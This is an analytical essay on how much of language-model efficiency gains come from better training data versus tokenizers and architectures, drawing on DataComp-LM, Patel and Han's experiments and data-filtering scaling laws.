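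Whether SuperBPE beats ordinary BPE also depends on the measure. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' results, ordinary BPE matches SuperBPE in bits per byte with about 15% less compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a third less at 2 × 10²¹. But Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, found that models using it did better across a large set of tasks. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, that study compared models of equal size and training compute, and their rankings by bits per byte and by task performance disagreed. SuperBPE may therefore save training compute for some purposes, but we can't tell how much from a benchmark advantage alone.

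Other designs have no fixed vocabulary. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) reads bytes and groups them into segments inside the model, starting a new segment where the next byte is hard to predict. A large central network then processes the segments. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models using a slightly simplified version of this design. With segments of about 4 bytes, BLT needed 37% more compute than BPE to reach the same bits per byte at 10²⁰ FLOP, but only 8% more at 10²¹. If the trend continues, BLT will overtake BPE at larger budgets.

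H-Net, another recent design, learns where to put segment boundaries. Limisiewicz and colleagues didn't test it because its segment length is hard to control. They do cite it among the designs that can beat subword models given enough training compute. Both designs came out after 2023, so these results have little relevance to progress up to then.

### Savings after training

Longer tokens can also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, even if they saved none in training, because generating each token takes roughly the same compute. SuperBPE encodes the same English text in about 26% fewer tokens than ordinary BPE, and Liu and colleagues report that it makes models substantially more efficient to run. A developer might choose it for that reason alone, so the spread of large vocabularies and long tokens isn't good evidence that they make training more efficient.

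Longer tokens aren't always the best way to reduce the compute needed to run a model, though. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared two BLT models that were trained with the same compute and needed about the same compute per byte to run. One had 3.3 billion parameters and 4-byte segments, and the other had 6.7 billion parameters and 8-byte segments. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and the larger one scored 68.6%.

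A better tokenizer can still save many tokens in languages other than English. In Ali and colleagues' comparison, the English tokenizer produces about 1.6 times as many tokens as the multilingual one for the same German text. Users would pay for those extra tokens every time the model read or wrote German.

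## How much compute do published dataset comparisons say better data saves?

The MIT figure of at most 3× describes the differences among several older web datasets, and the best dataset in the same source saves more. Gundlach and colleagues took the figure from *DataComp-LM* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared MoE and dense models. When the scores are converted into compute, the older datasets are within about 2× of one another, and the new *DataComp-LM* dataset saves 3× to 8× compared with the oldest. These figures are for an average over 22 benchmark tasks. Results on other benchmarks can be very different, and even which of two datasets looks better can change.

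### Why the choice of test matters

Filtering can lower a model's loss on its own dataset by leaving text that is easier to predict, as happened with FineWeb-Edu. Testing every model on the same outside text avoids this problem, but it favors models trained on pages similar to the test text, which will predict it well even if they are no more capable in general. Researchers therefore mostly compare datasets by benchmark scores.

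A benchmark can be used to estimate a compute-equivalent gain only if scores on the older dataset rise steadily with compute. This often isn't true of MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When Li, Fang and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from each of four older datasets, the models scored between 25.1% and 26.5%, barely better than guessing. Their new dataset gave 42.2%. These runs don't show how much compute the older datasets would need to reach that score, because their scores had hardly begun to rise.

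Small decisions in curation can also change one benchmark score greatly while barely changing another. In one test, the team varied the shortest repeated passage that their deduplication program could delete. With a minimum of 5 tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 44.5 on the 22-task average and 32.5% on MMLU. With a minimum of 13, it scored 45.3 and 44.3%, though the two runs also split the dataset into different numbers of pieces. MMLU probably suffered under the 5-token minimum because that setting deletes short lines that recur across the web, and multiple-choice questions consist largely of short lines.

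### How DataComp-LM builds and tests datasets

DataComp-LM is a competition in which participants change only the training data. It has five compute scales, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens (2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens (1.1 × 10²² FLOP). The competition fixes the architecture, learning rate and number of tokens at each scale. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks after rescaling each so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On a four-way multiple-choice test, 62.5% accuracy becomes a score of 50.

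A fixed training recipe could happen to favor one dataset. To check, the team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on three datasets with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The datasets ranked in the same order every time, although the gap between the best and worst varied from 4.2 to 6.5 points.

The raw material is 240 trillion tokens of text from web pages that Common Crawl collected between 2013 and 2022. Li, Fang and colleagues made their dataset, DCLM-Baseline, by extracting the text from the pages again, removing spam and other junk with simple rules, deleting duplicates, and keeping the 10% of the remaining documents that a classifier rated highest.

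The classifier, built with the fastText program, looks only at which words and pairs of adjacent words a document contains. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, used as bad examples. The good examples were instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored much higher on CORE when the classifier learned from these good examples (41.0) than when it learned from Wikipedia instead (35.7).

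Human ratings were a poor guide to which filter would work best. Sixteen AI researchers and students rated about 500 documents for usefulness in training. The filter that best matched their ratings was a language model prompted to judge each document. Training on the data it selected gave a CORE score of about 28.5, while several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31. "Better data" in this comparison therefore means text that raises benchmark scores, even if people would not rate it highly.

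DCLM-Baseline is free to use, but one of the project's leaders, Alexandros Dimakis, also lists an affiliation with Bespoke Labs, a data-curation company.

### Reading off the 3×

Gundlach and colleagues don't show how they arrived at a factor of three, but readers can reconstruct an estimate from the published scores. A model with about 3 billion parameters, trained on 56 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, scored 37.1 on CORE, as did a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of C4. The first run took about 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the second 5.7 × 10²¹, so training on DCLM-Baseline reduced the compute needed for that score by a factor of 6.1.

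Such exact matches are rare. For the other comparisons, we interpolate between the C4 runs, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The table gives the resulting gains over C4. The "best older dataset" is whichever of RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma scored highest at that scale. For the last row, we extend C4's line beyond its largest run, so that estimate is less reliable.

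| Training compute | Best older dataset | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.7× | 3.4× | 3.2× |
| 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.5× | 1.8× | 3.7× |
| 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.1× | not tested | 6.1× |
| 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.0× | 1.5× | about 8× |

The older datasets are well within a factor of three of one another. At 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, DCLM-Baseline's gain is 6.1× over C4, the weakest baseline, and 2.9× over RefinedWeb, the best older dataset at the two larger scales.

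These conversions are sensitive to noise. Different parts of the paper give DCLM-Baseline scores of 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 at the 1.4-billion-parameter scale, which imply gains over C4 of 3.7×, 4.6× and 5.4×. The team acknowledges that it couldn't sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs. The increase down the last column may be real, but it is based on a handful of models.

Training settings matter about as much as the choice among older datasets. With an earlier, lower learning rate, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on C4 scored 34.2 instead of 37.1. On C4's own curve, that difference corresponds to about 2.2× in compute. Models trained on the other three older datasets improved by similar amounts, so comparing datasets under the same training recipe is still fair. Someone comparing models from different laboratories could easily mistake better tuning for better data.

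The same curve shows which curation steps helped. At the 1.4-billion-parameter scale, replacing Common Crawl's pre-extracted text with text from a better extraction program raised the CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1, equivalent to about 2.2× as much compute. In a separate test, deduplication raised the score from 24.7 to 26.8, or about 1.5×. The classifier raised it from 27.5 to 30.2, or about 1.7×. Much of the saving therefore came from routine cleaning, such as removing menus and copyright notices from web pages.

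### Where the 10× comes from

Gundlach and colleagues write that the DataComp-LM team claims a 10× efficiency gain for its dataset. But the two multipliers the team highlights are 7× and 6.6×, both from comparisons with Meta's models.

The 7× figure comes from comparing a model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. The DCLM-Baseline model scored about the same on CORE (48.9 against 49.2) and 5 percentage points higher on MMLU. Since the models are about the same size, the ratio of their training compute is nearly the ratio of their training tokens.

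The 6.6× figure comes from comparing a longer run, on 2.6 trillion tokens, with Llama 3 8B, which used 15 trillion. It calls for more caution than the 7×. The DataComp-LM model scored slightly lower on both CORE (57.1 against 57.6) and MMLU (63.7% against 66.2%). Its training text also included code and mathematics from other datasets, and it used several tricks that the standard recipe leaves out. In addition, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is efficient for a model of its size. By Chinchilla's loss formula, the advantage that Llama 3 8B gets from its extra size and tokens would require only about four times as much compute if both models had the best balance of parameters and tokens. The same correction reduces the 7× only slightly, to 6.4×.

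The 10× may come from the paper's chart, which plots scores against compute for many open models. The chart gives very different multiples depending on which model is compared. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline slightly outscored Falcon 7B on CORE with about a seventh of the tokens, and OLMo 7B with about a fourteenth.

Such ratios can be very misleading. The smallest OLMo model has 1.2 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a version of Dolma. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored slightly higher with about one sixtieth of the compute. But when Li, Fang and colleagues trained their own models on Dolma, DCLM-Baseline's compute gain over Dolma at that scale was only about 2.9×. Most of the apparent 60× gain therefore comes from how OLMo's developers trained their model, including their decision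 to train such a small model for so long.

### Can older datasets bound the gain from newer ones?

The 3× figure is too low to be an upper bound on what better data can do. That four older datasets were similar doesn't limit how good the next one can be, and DCLM-Baseline beat C4 by more than 3× in the same experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb could have a larger impact, citing an experiment by Patel and Han.

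They can fairly reply that their main estimate ends in 2023, before DCLM-Baseline existed. But the four older datasets are also a poor record of progress up to then. The estimate starts in 2012, and the oldest dataset, C4, dates from 2019, so the spread of 2× or 3× among them doesn't measure how much C4 improved on earlier text. The MIT team also trained its LSTM on C4, so its version of 2012 technology benefited from a much later dataset.

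Closed developers may also have had better data than the public did. RedPajama was an open attempt to copy the dataset behind Meta's first Llama models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of RedPajama scored 39.4 on CORE, while Meta's model with the same size and token count scored 46.3. Differences in training could explain part of this gap, but it is larger than any gap among the four older datasets in the controlled runs. If much of it comes from data, a bound based on public datasets was already too low for 2023.

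### FineWeb-Edu and the choice of benchmark

FineWeb-Edu contains web pages that a model-based filter classified as educational. On CORE, its compute gain over C4 falls from 3.4× in the smallest runs to 1.5× in 6.9-billion-parameter models. At that larger size, models trained on FineWeb-Edu score slightly lower than those trained on RefinedWeb (38.7 against 39.7).

That ranking reverses on MMLU. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%, while Falcon 7B, trained mostly on RefinedWeb, scored 27.4% after 1 trillion tokens. By this measure, FineWeb-Edu reduces the compute needed by a factor of more than 3.6. On CORE, Falcon was ahead, 44.1 to 41.9. Educational pages help more with MMLU than with the varied tasks in CORE, probably because MMLU's questions are like those in school and university exams.

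Even the scoring method can change the result. A program can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D or to the full answers. When Li, Fang and colleagues graded MMLU by full answers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline did about equally well at the largest scale, but DCLM-Baseline was ahead by nearly 10 points when they graded by letters. When the prompt for letter grading also included example questions, DCLM-Baseline was ahead even with half the compute. So its compute gain over FineWeb-Edu on the same questions is either about 1× or more than 2×, depending on the scoring method.

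The benchmark gains may still be real. DataComp-LM removed the passages in its dataset that overlapped with MMLU questions and retrained the model, and the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked test questions don't explain the result. But a dataset can suit a benchmark without containing its questions, and the good examples used to train DataComp-LM's classifier were mostly questions or instructions followed by answers.

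### Synthetic text

Developers can also use one language model to write training text for another. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-like material generated by OpenAI's GPT models. WRAP, a later method, takes less compute because it generates the text with models of only 1.8 billion or 7 billion parameters.

DataComp-LM reports a CORE score of 39.8 for Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. To reach nearly the same score, a model trained on RefinedWeb needed about 4.9 times as much compute, and one trained on DCLM-Baseline needed about 1.5 times as much. On MMLU, Phi-1.5 scored 43.4%, slightly more than a DCLM-Baseline model trained with 4.9 times as much compute. Compared with well-filtered web text, synthetic textbooks therefore seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 on CORE and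 about five on MMLU. Different teams trained these models, so other differences in training may explain some of the gain.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Some researchers believe data has contributed far more than 3×. The opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter leans toward this view and credits the best argument for it to Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data-related costs, and Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had revenue of over $1 billion.

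For example, Qwen3, a later family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but is far more capable. By this argument, a developer limited to text like Llama 2's would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, however much of that text was available. The large Phi gains also support this view.

This argument is based on experience in the field, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text and its developers put more work into post-training. A better test would be to train an old and a new architecture on both old and new data, with the same compute, and see which change mattered more.

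The argument also concerns a different kind of progress from the one the MIT study set out to explain. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and an older text collection. Thousands of synthetic math problems could greatly improve a model's benchmark scores without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia. Data could therefore explain most of the recent benchmark gains but little of the 22,000×. For the same reason, a 3× gain on CORE would not necessarily count as 3× in that estimate.

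Training on data aimed at benchmarks can also inflate the apparent compute saving. The DataComp-LM team's largest model solved only 2.1% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After further training on instructions and answers, which added about 3% to its total tokens, it solved 52.5%, while its MMLU and CORE scores fell by about a point. Anyone who measured progress by GSM8K alone would credit the extra tokens with a very large compute saving. The Epoch AI piece treats this problem as a reason for only slightly more skepticism about fast progress, because models generalize to some extent beyond the benchmarks.

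Its author also doubts that data explains everything, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very rapid progress. But capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and the author thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose gains depend on scale do.

### Counting the teacher's compute

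Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. The usual example is DistilBERT, which according to Epoch AI kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of more than 30×, but only for someone who already has BERT. Training both models takes 103% of the compute needed to train BERT alone.

Synthetic text raises the same issue. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model rephrases web pages without changing their length. It uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and again for each token it writes, or 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token of new text. That is over three times the 8.4 × 10⁹ FLOP needed to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the token. Even if the rephrased text cuts training compute by a factor of 3, the developer uses more compute in total than by training on the original pages. If ten such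 models train on the same rephrased text, total compute falls by a factor of 2.25. If the model being trained has 70 billion parameters, producing the text adds only about 7% to the training compute.

Filtering can also use compute that these comparisons leave out. If a 7-billion-parameter model read every document and the developer kept a tenth of the text, the filtering would take about 17 times as much compute as training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on what remained. The fastText classifier avoids nearly all of this compute. But many of its examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, which includes text that OpenAI's models wrote, so DCLM-Baseline still depends partly on compute that no one counted.

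Researchers also disagree about whether to credit gains from synthetic text to data. Some consider these gains algorithmic, because better synthetic text comes from a better procedure for making it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games it played against itself, and few people would attribute its success to better data. Others reserve the word "algorithmic" for changes to how a model learns, such as a new architecture or optimizer. If a developer trains the same transformer in the same way on web pages and on synthetic textbooks, any difference in the result comes from the data.

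Some cases don't fit either view. Mathematics problems with checkable answers became far more valuable once developers had a reinforcement-learning method that could train models on them. The method can't be used without the problems, so no experiment can assign the combined gain to one or the other. A distilled model can also keep improving at a fixed size because its teachers improve. Its developers may then report steady progress in data when the cause is someone else's larger training run.

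## Do direct experiments confirm the data estimate, and does it hold at larger scale?

The most direct experiment so far found a 12× gain from better data, four times the MIT figure. But its models were small, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Other experiments suggest that strict filtering helps less as compute grows, because developers run out of filtered text and have to repeat it.

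### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* called for a version of the MIT experiments that used more compute and also measured the gains from data. Patel and Han (2026) did part of this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text dataset and one open model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and training settings).

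The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that were popular on Reddit. The newest is Ultra-FineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models using recipes from different years on datasets from different years, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tuned the learning rate, used one tokenizer throughout, and repeated runs with different random seeds. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. Such a model is tiny by commercial standards, but 10¹⁹ FLOP is over 6,000 times the compute of each MIT ablation run.

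Patel and Han compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by loss, because the datasets differed. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found a gain of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from model recipes, and the two gains were mostly independent. Spread evenly over six years, that is about 1.5× a year for data and 1.24× a year for model recipes.

The model gain is larger than the 1.3× that Gundlach and colleagues measured when they reverted four transformer refinements together. Patel and Han compared recipes that differ in more ways, including the optimizer and many settings, and they measured benchmark scores at a much larger scale. Either difference could explain the gap.

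### Reading a multiplier from the scores

Researchers read a multiplier from score curves the same way they do from loss curves. With a gain of 12×, training on the new dataset takes 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old one's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and both amounts are within the range that Patel and Han tested.

Training on the old dataset would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the score the new dataset reaches at 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is beyond the largest run, so the comparison requires extending the old dataset's curve. Some of the points in Patel and Han's results are extrapolations.

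Benchmark scores are also noisier than loss, as Patel and Han acknowledge. Progress isn't smooth from year to year, and the GPT-NeoX recipe and the Pile, a large mixed dataset, both depart from the trend. So the six-year totals are more reliable than the change in any single year.

### Why 12× instead of 3×?

The MIT figure describes the spread among four older web datasets, the newest from 2023, while Patel and Han's comparison ends with a 2025 dataset built with much better filters. *DataComp-LM* allows a closer comparison. Its scores at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice Patel and Han's largest budget, imply gains over C4 of 3.2× for DCLM-Baseline and 3.4× for FineWeb-Edu. Newer datasets alone therefore don't explain the 12× figure, and a factor of about 3.6 remains unexplained.

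Part of the difference may come from the choice of starting dataset. C4 and OpenWebText both date from 2019, and Patel and Han chose OpenWebText to represent that year because it is closer to GPT-2's training text. If C4 is much better than OpenWebText on these benchmarks, starting from C4 would have given a much smaller gain. The choice of final dataset also matters. Ultra-FineWeb may be considerably better than DCLM-Baseline, or it may just suit OLMES.

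The benchmarks also differ. FineWeb-Edu's gain varied widely between CORE (the *DataComp-LM* average) and MMLU, so a twofold or threefold difference between CORE and OLMES wouldn't be surprising.

Scale is a weaker explanation. Patel and Han used smaller budgets than most of those in *DataComp-LM*, but its results don't show that gains from better data are generally larger in small runs. As compute increased, FineWeb-Edu's gain over C4 shrank, while DCLM-Baseline's grew.

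Nanochat, a small open-source project, provides a rough check. It trains a model to match GPT-2's CORE score for $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting this 600× into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from faster code and 8× from better data. These are guesses that have to multiply to 600, but the 8× appeared months before Patel and Han's results and is much closer to 12× than one might expect from the MIT figure. The starting points are nearly the same, since nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu and GPT-2 trained on the dataset that OpenWebText imitates.

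I therefore think 12× is a plausible estimate for small models tested on easy questions, with OpenWebText as the baseline. It is further evidence that an upper bound of 3× is too low.

### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much compute efficiency as models did. That ratio depends on which model improvements they counted, and they didn't test mixture-of-experts (MoE), which saves compute even at this scale. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a saving of 2.6× to 3.6× for sparse MoE designs at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If that gain applied equally to benchmark scores and multiplied with the 3.7× for models, model improvements would total about 10× to 13×, roughly the same as data.

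They also left out synthetic text, which could increase the gain from data. They write that they have "not at all investigated" whether it can enlarge a dataset without making models worse. Every run used the same tokenizer, so the experiment excludes any gain from tokenizers. It also stops at pretraining, so it can't measure progress in post-training.

Experiments with small models also capture little of the value of innovations that make large training runs possible. Patel and Han point out that much research on models has served this purpose. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many well-known innovations fix such problems. Their value is harder to express as a multiplier. If GPT-2's recipe failed completely at 10²⁵ FLOP, no amount of extra compute would make up for it, so the gain from a newer recipe would have no finite value.

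### Strict filters run out of text

Patel and Han expect the gains from better data to matter less in larger models, for two reasons. A small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can absorb poor text along with good. A large training run also needs more text, and a strict filter may not leave enough.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives DCLM-Baseline as an example of the shortage. This dataset contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, selected from a pool of 240 trillion. By the Chinchilla rule, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 20 trillion tokens, which would take more than five passes through DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues that found diminishing returns from repeated text after about four passes.

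A dense model that follows the Chinchilla rule starts repeating DCLM-Baseline at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and starts a fifth pass at about 7 × 10²⁵. Developers often use far more text per parameter than the rule prescribes, up to 100 times as much for frontier models, according to Patel and Han. At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, a model of 1.9 billion parameters would finish the first pass at only 4 × 10²² FLOP.

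A model learns less from most unfiltered text than from filtered text on the first reading, but there is so much unfiltered text that a developer rarely has to repeat any. As the compute budget grows, the best filter should therefore become looser.

### When the best images stop being the best

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this trade-off in models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. One filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images, as scored by an existing model. They compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered pairs for different lengths of time.

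After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, training on the filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered data scored higher. By then, training had used each filtered pair more than 30 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times.

To predict where such crossings happen, Goyal and colleagues modified an ordinary scaling law. Without repetition, the error after n examples is

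y = a·n^b + d,

where d is the irreducible error and b is negative. A more negative b means that the error falls faster, so it serves as a measure of data quality. In their fits, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the worst group they tested. When a model sees the same data again, b shrinks:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ).

Here τ is the number of repeats after which the data is half as useful. If τ is 4 for the best tenth, b is −0.09 on the fifth pass, so these pairs help less than the worst group does on its first pass. In Goyal and colleagues' results, the best group did fall behind the worst after the fourth pass.

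The best filter therefore depends on how long training lasts. In their fitted curves for ImageNet accuracy, keeping the top 10% of pairs was best for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. A filter chosen by testing in only one of these ranges would be the wrong choice for the others.

We shouldn't apply the exact crossing points to language models. Image-caption models learn by comparing each pair with many others, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the possible comparisons. Developers also commonly repeat image-caption data 30 or 40 times, but rarely train language models on the same text more than three or four times. Goyal and colleagues also warn that the unfiltered data might take longer to catch up if the original pool were ten times as large.

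### Unfiltered text with enough compute

Mohri and colleagues ran the equivalent test for language models. They asked which dataset would give the lowest loss if compute were no constraint:

L*(D) = the minimum, over model size M and training length N, of the loss after training on D.

The researchers couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens. This kept the relative sizes of the datasets realistic.

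| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 340 million |
| Little repeated text | 45.3% | 300 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 190 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM-Baseline process | 2.1% | 14 million |

The team trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each dataset, for many different lengths of time. They tested the models on three outside datasets: C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are themselves filtered, and one of synthetic text.

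The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six datasets at low compute, but with enough compute, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any filtered version. Even after training on 100 billion tokens, the smallest model never did as well on the unfiltered sample as on the four more loosely filtered versions, so extra training time doesn't seem to be enough if the model is too small.

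The DCLM-Baseline sample may have given worse results than the unfiltered sample only because it was so small. To check, Mohri and colleagues increased it to 100 million tokens, more than remained after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They then deliberately made the data worse by adding documents with the words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original sample. After training on about 11 billion tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled text. The exception was the largest mixture, on which the model was still improving when training stopped. A scrambled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words go together. Adding random strings of letters, which contain no such information, did little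 harm to the larger models.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters, in which a linear network has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. If the network has enough capacity, measured by the rank of its weight matrix, it can learn every task perfectly, and the useless tasks don't interfere with the useful ones. If it has too little, some tasks have to share capacity, and errors remain. Real transformers are far more complicated, but the experiments are consistent with the model.

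However, according to Mohri and colleagues, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that repeating high-quality text until it matched the size of a loosely filtered dataset could give better results when compute was limited.

### How far away is the crossing point?

The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb for samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text was better after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, about three passes for 2 billion tokens and about ten for 10 billion. These correspond to roughly 4 × 10¹⁸, 4 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much compute. Larger models needed fewer passes.

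Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens and predict a crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten times the compute of the training runs projected by 2030 in one forecast they cite.

They made the prediction in two ways, and both put the crossing at around 10³⁰ FLOP. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at that compute means a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 passes through the pool. The other assumes four passes, which means about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because these are very different training runs and both predictions extrapolate from a pool 24,000 times smaller. I take 10³⁰ only as a sign that the crossing is far beyond current budgets.

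Forethought reasonably cites this work as evidence that some gains shrink as compute grows, but the projection also implies that filtering still helps at today's largest compute budgets. The projection compares RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the pool, with no filtering. A filter that keeps 2% should fall behind a moderately loose one at a much smaller compute budget than the one at which RefinedWeb falls behind no filtering.

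Even the "no filter" data had some curation. Mohri and colleagues took their text from the *DataComp-LM* pool, which already uses a better program to extract text from web pages. Better extraction was worth about 2.2× in the *DataComp-LM* scores, and it doesn't shrink the pool the way a strict filter does. Its gains may therefore last longer than those from stricter selection.

The experiments have other limits. They covered only dense models, without synthetic text or post-training, and MoE models may be more sensitive to bad text. They mainly measured loss, whereas Patel and Han used benchmark scores. Mohri and colleagues also tested three easy benchmarks and found roughly the same pattern, but with much more noise. Some bad text could also do lasting harm, such as pages that state falsehoods in the style of reliable ones. In a small check of pages related to MMLU questions, Mohri and colleagues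 found that at least ten times as many supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

### Could better selection help more at larger scale?

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. Under a power law, each new example improves a model less than the one before, partly because much of the data is redundant. Reducing the error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data. If a developer could select the examples that would still improve the model, the error might fall exponentially with the size of the training set.

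They worked this out for a perceptron, a very simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. A trial classifier trains briefly, then scores every example by how clearly it falls on the correct side of the boundary. The developer keeps the hardest examples and trains a new classifier on them. If the developer always keeps the same share, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the usual power law. To sustain the faster improvement, the developer has to keep a smaller share as the original pool grows.

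Which examples to keep also depends on the amount of data. With a small pool, keeping the easy examples works better, because the model hasn't yet learned the basics. Sorscher and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers, including signs of faster-than-power-law improvement on ImageNet. But most of the ten scoring methods they tested on ImageNet worked poorly, and the best existing ones needed a lot of compute.

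*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes that scoring methods of this kind can beat the power law. Beating it requires throwing away most of the data, but the paper reports that most of these methods do worse than picking examples at random when they keep 30% or less. Web filters such as DCLM-Baseline keep far less than 30% and still help, but they mainly remove junk, which is easier than ranking useful examples by difficulty.

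Sorscher and colleagues' result is consistent with the experiments on unfiltered text, because it applies when the pool of raw data grows along with the training set. A developer with more raw text than it has the compute to train on can filter more strictly. Language-model developers are increasingly short of text instead, since their compute budgets are growing faster than the web. Unless synthetic text makes up the shortfall, they will have to loosen their filters.

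### The baseline runs out of text too

Patel and Han's 12× could grow at larger scale, even while the advantage of strict filtering over loose filtering shrinks, because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens and newer datasets are far larger. By the Chinchilla rule, a dense model would finish its first pass through OpenWebText at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just above the largest budget in the experiment. At 10²² FLOP, it would need about 20 passes. Much of the extra gain from newer datasets would come from having more text, which a developer in 2019 could also have had by collecting more pages.

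## Can the separate gains be multiplied into a total?

Multiplying separate gains can easily give too high a total. Two experiments measured both the separate gains and the combined gain, and in each the product of the separate gains was nearly three times the measured combined gain. The historical estimate of 22,000× is too uncertain to show whether a product is right, because very different products would fit it.

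### Old parts in a new model

Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four parts of their modern one: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. If the gains from their separate ablations multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured a gain of 1.33×. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×.

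The second result adds little to the first, because the 21.7× includes the 3.55×. Dividing 21.7× by 3.55× leaves 6.1× for the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer, and dividing the measured 7.9× by 1.33× leaves 5.9×. These two figures are close, so nearly all of the excess comes from the same four parts.

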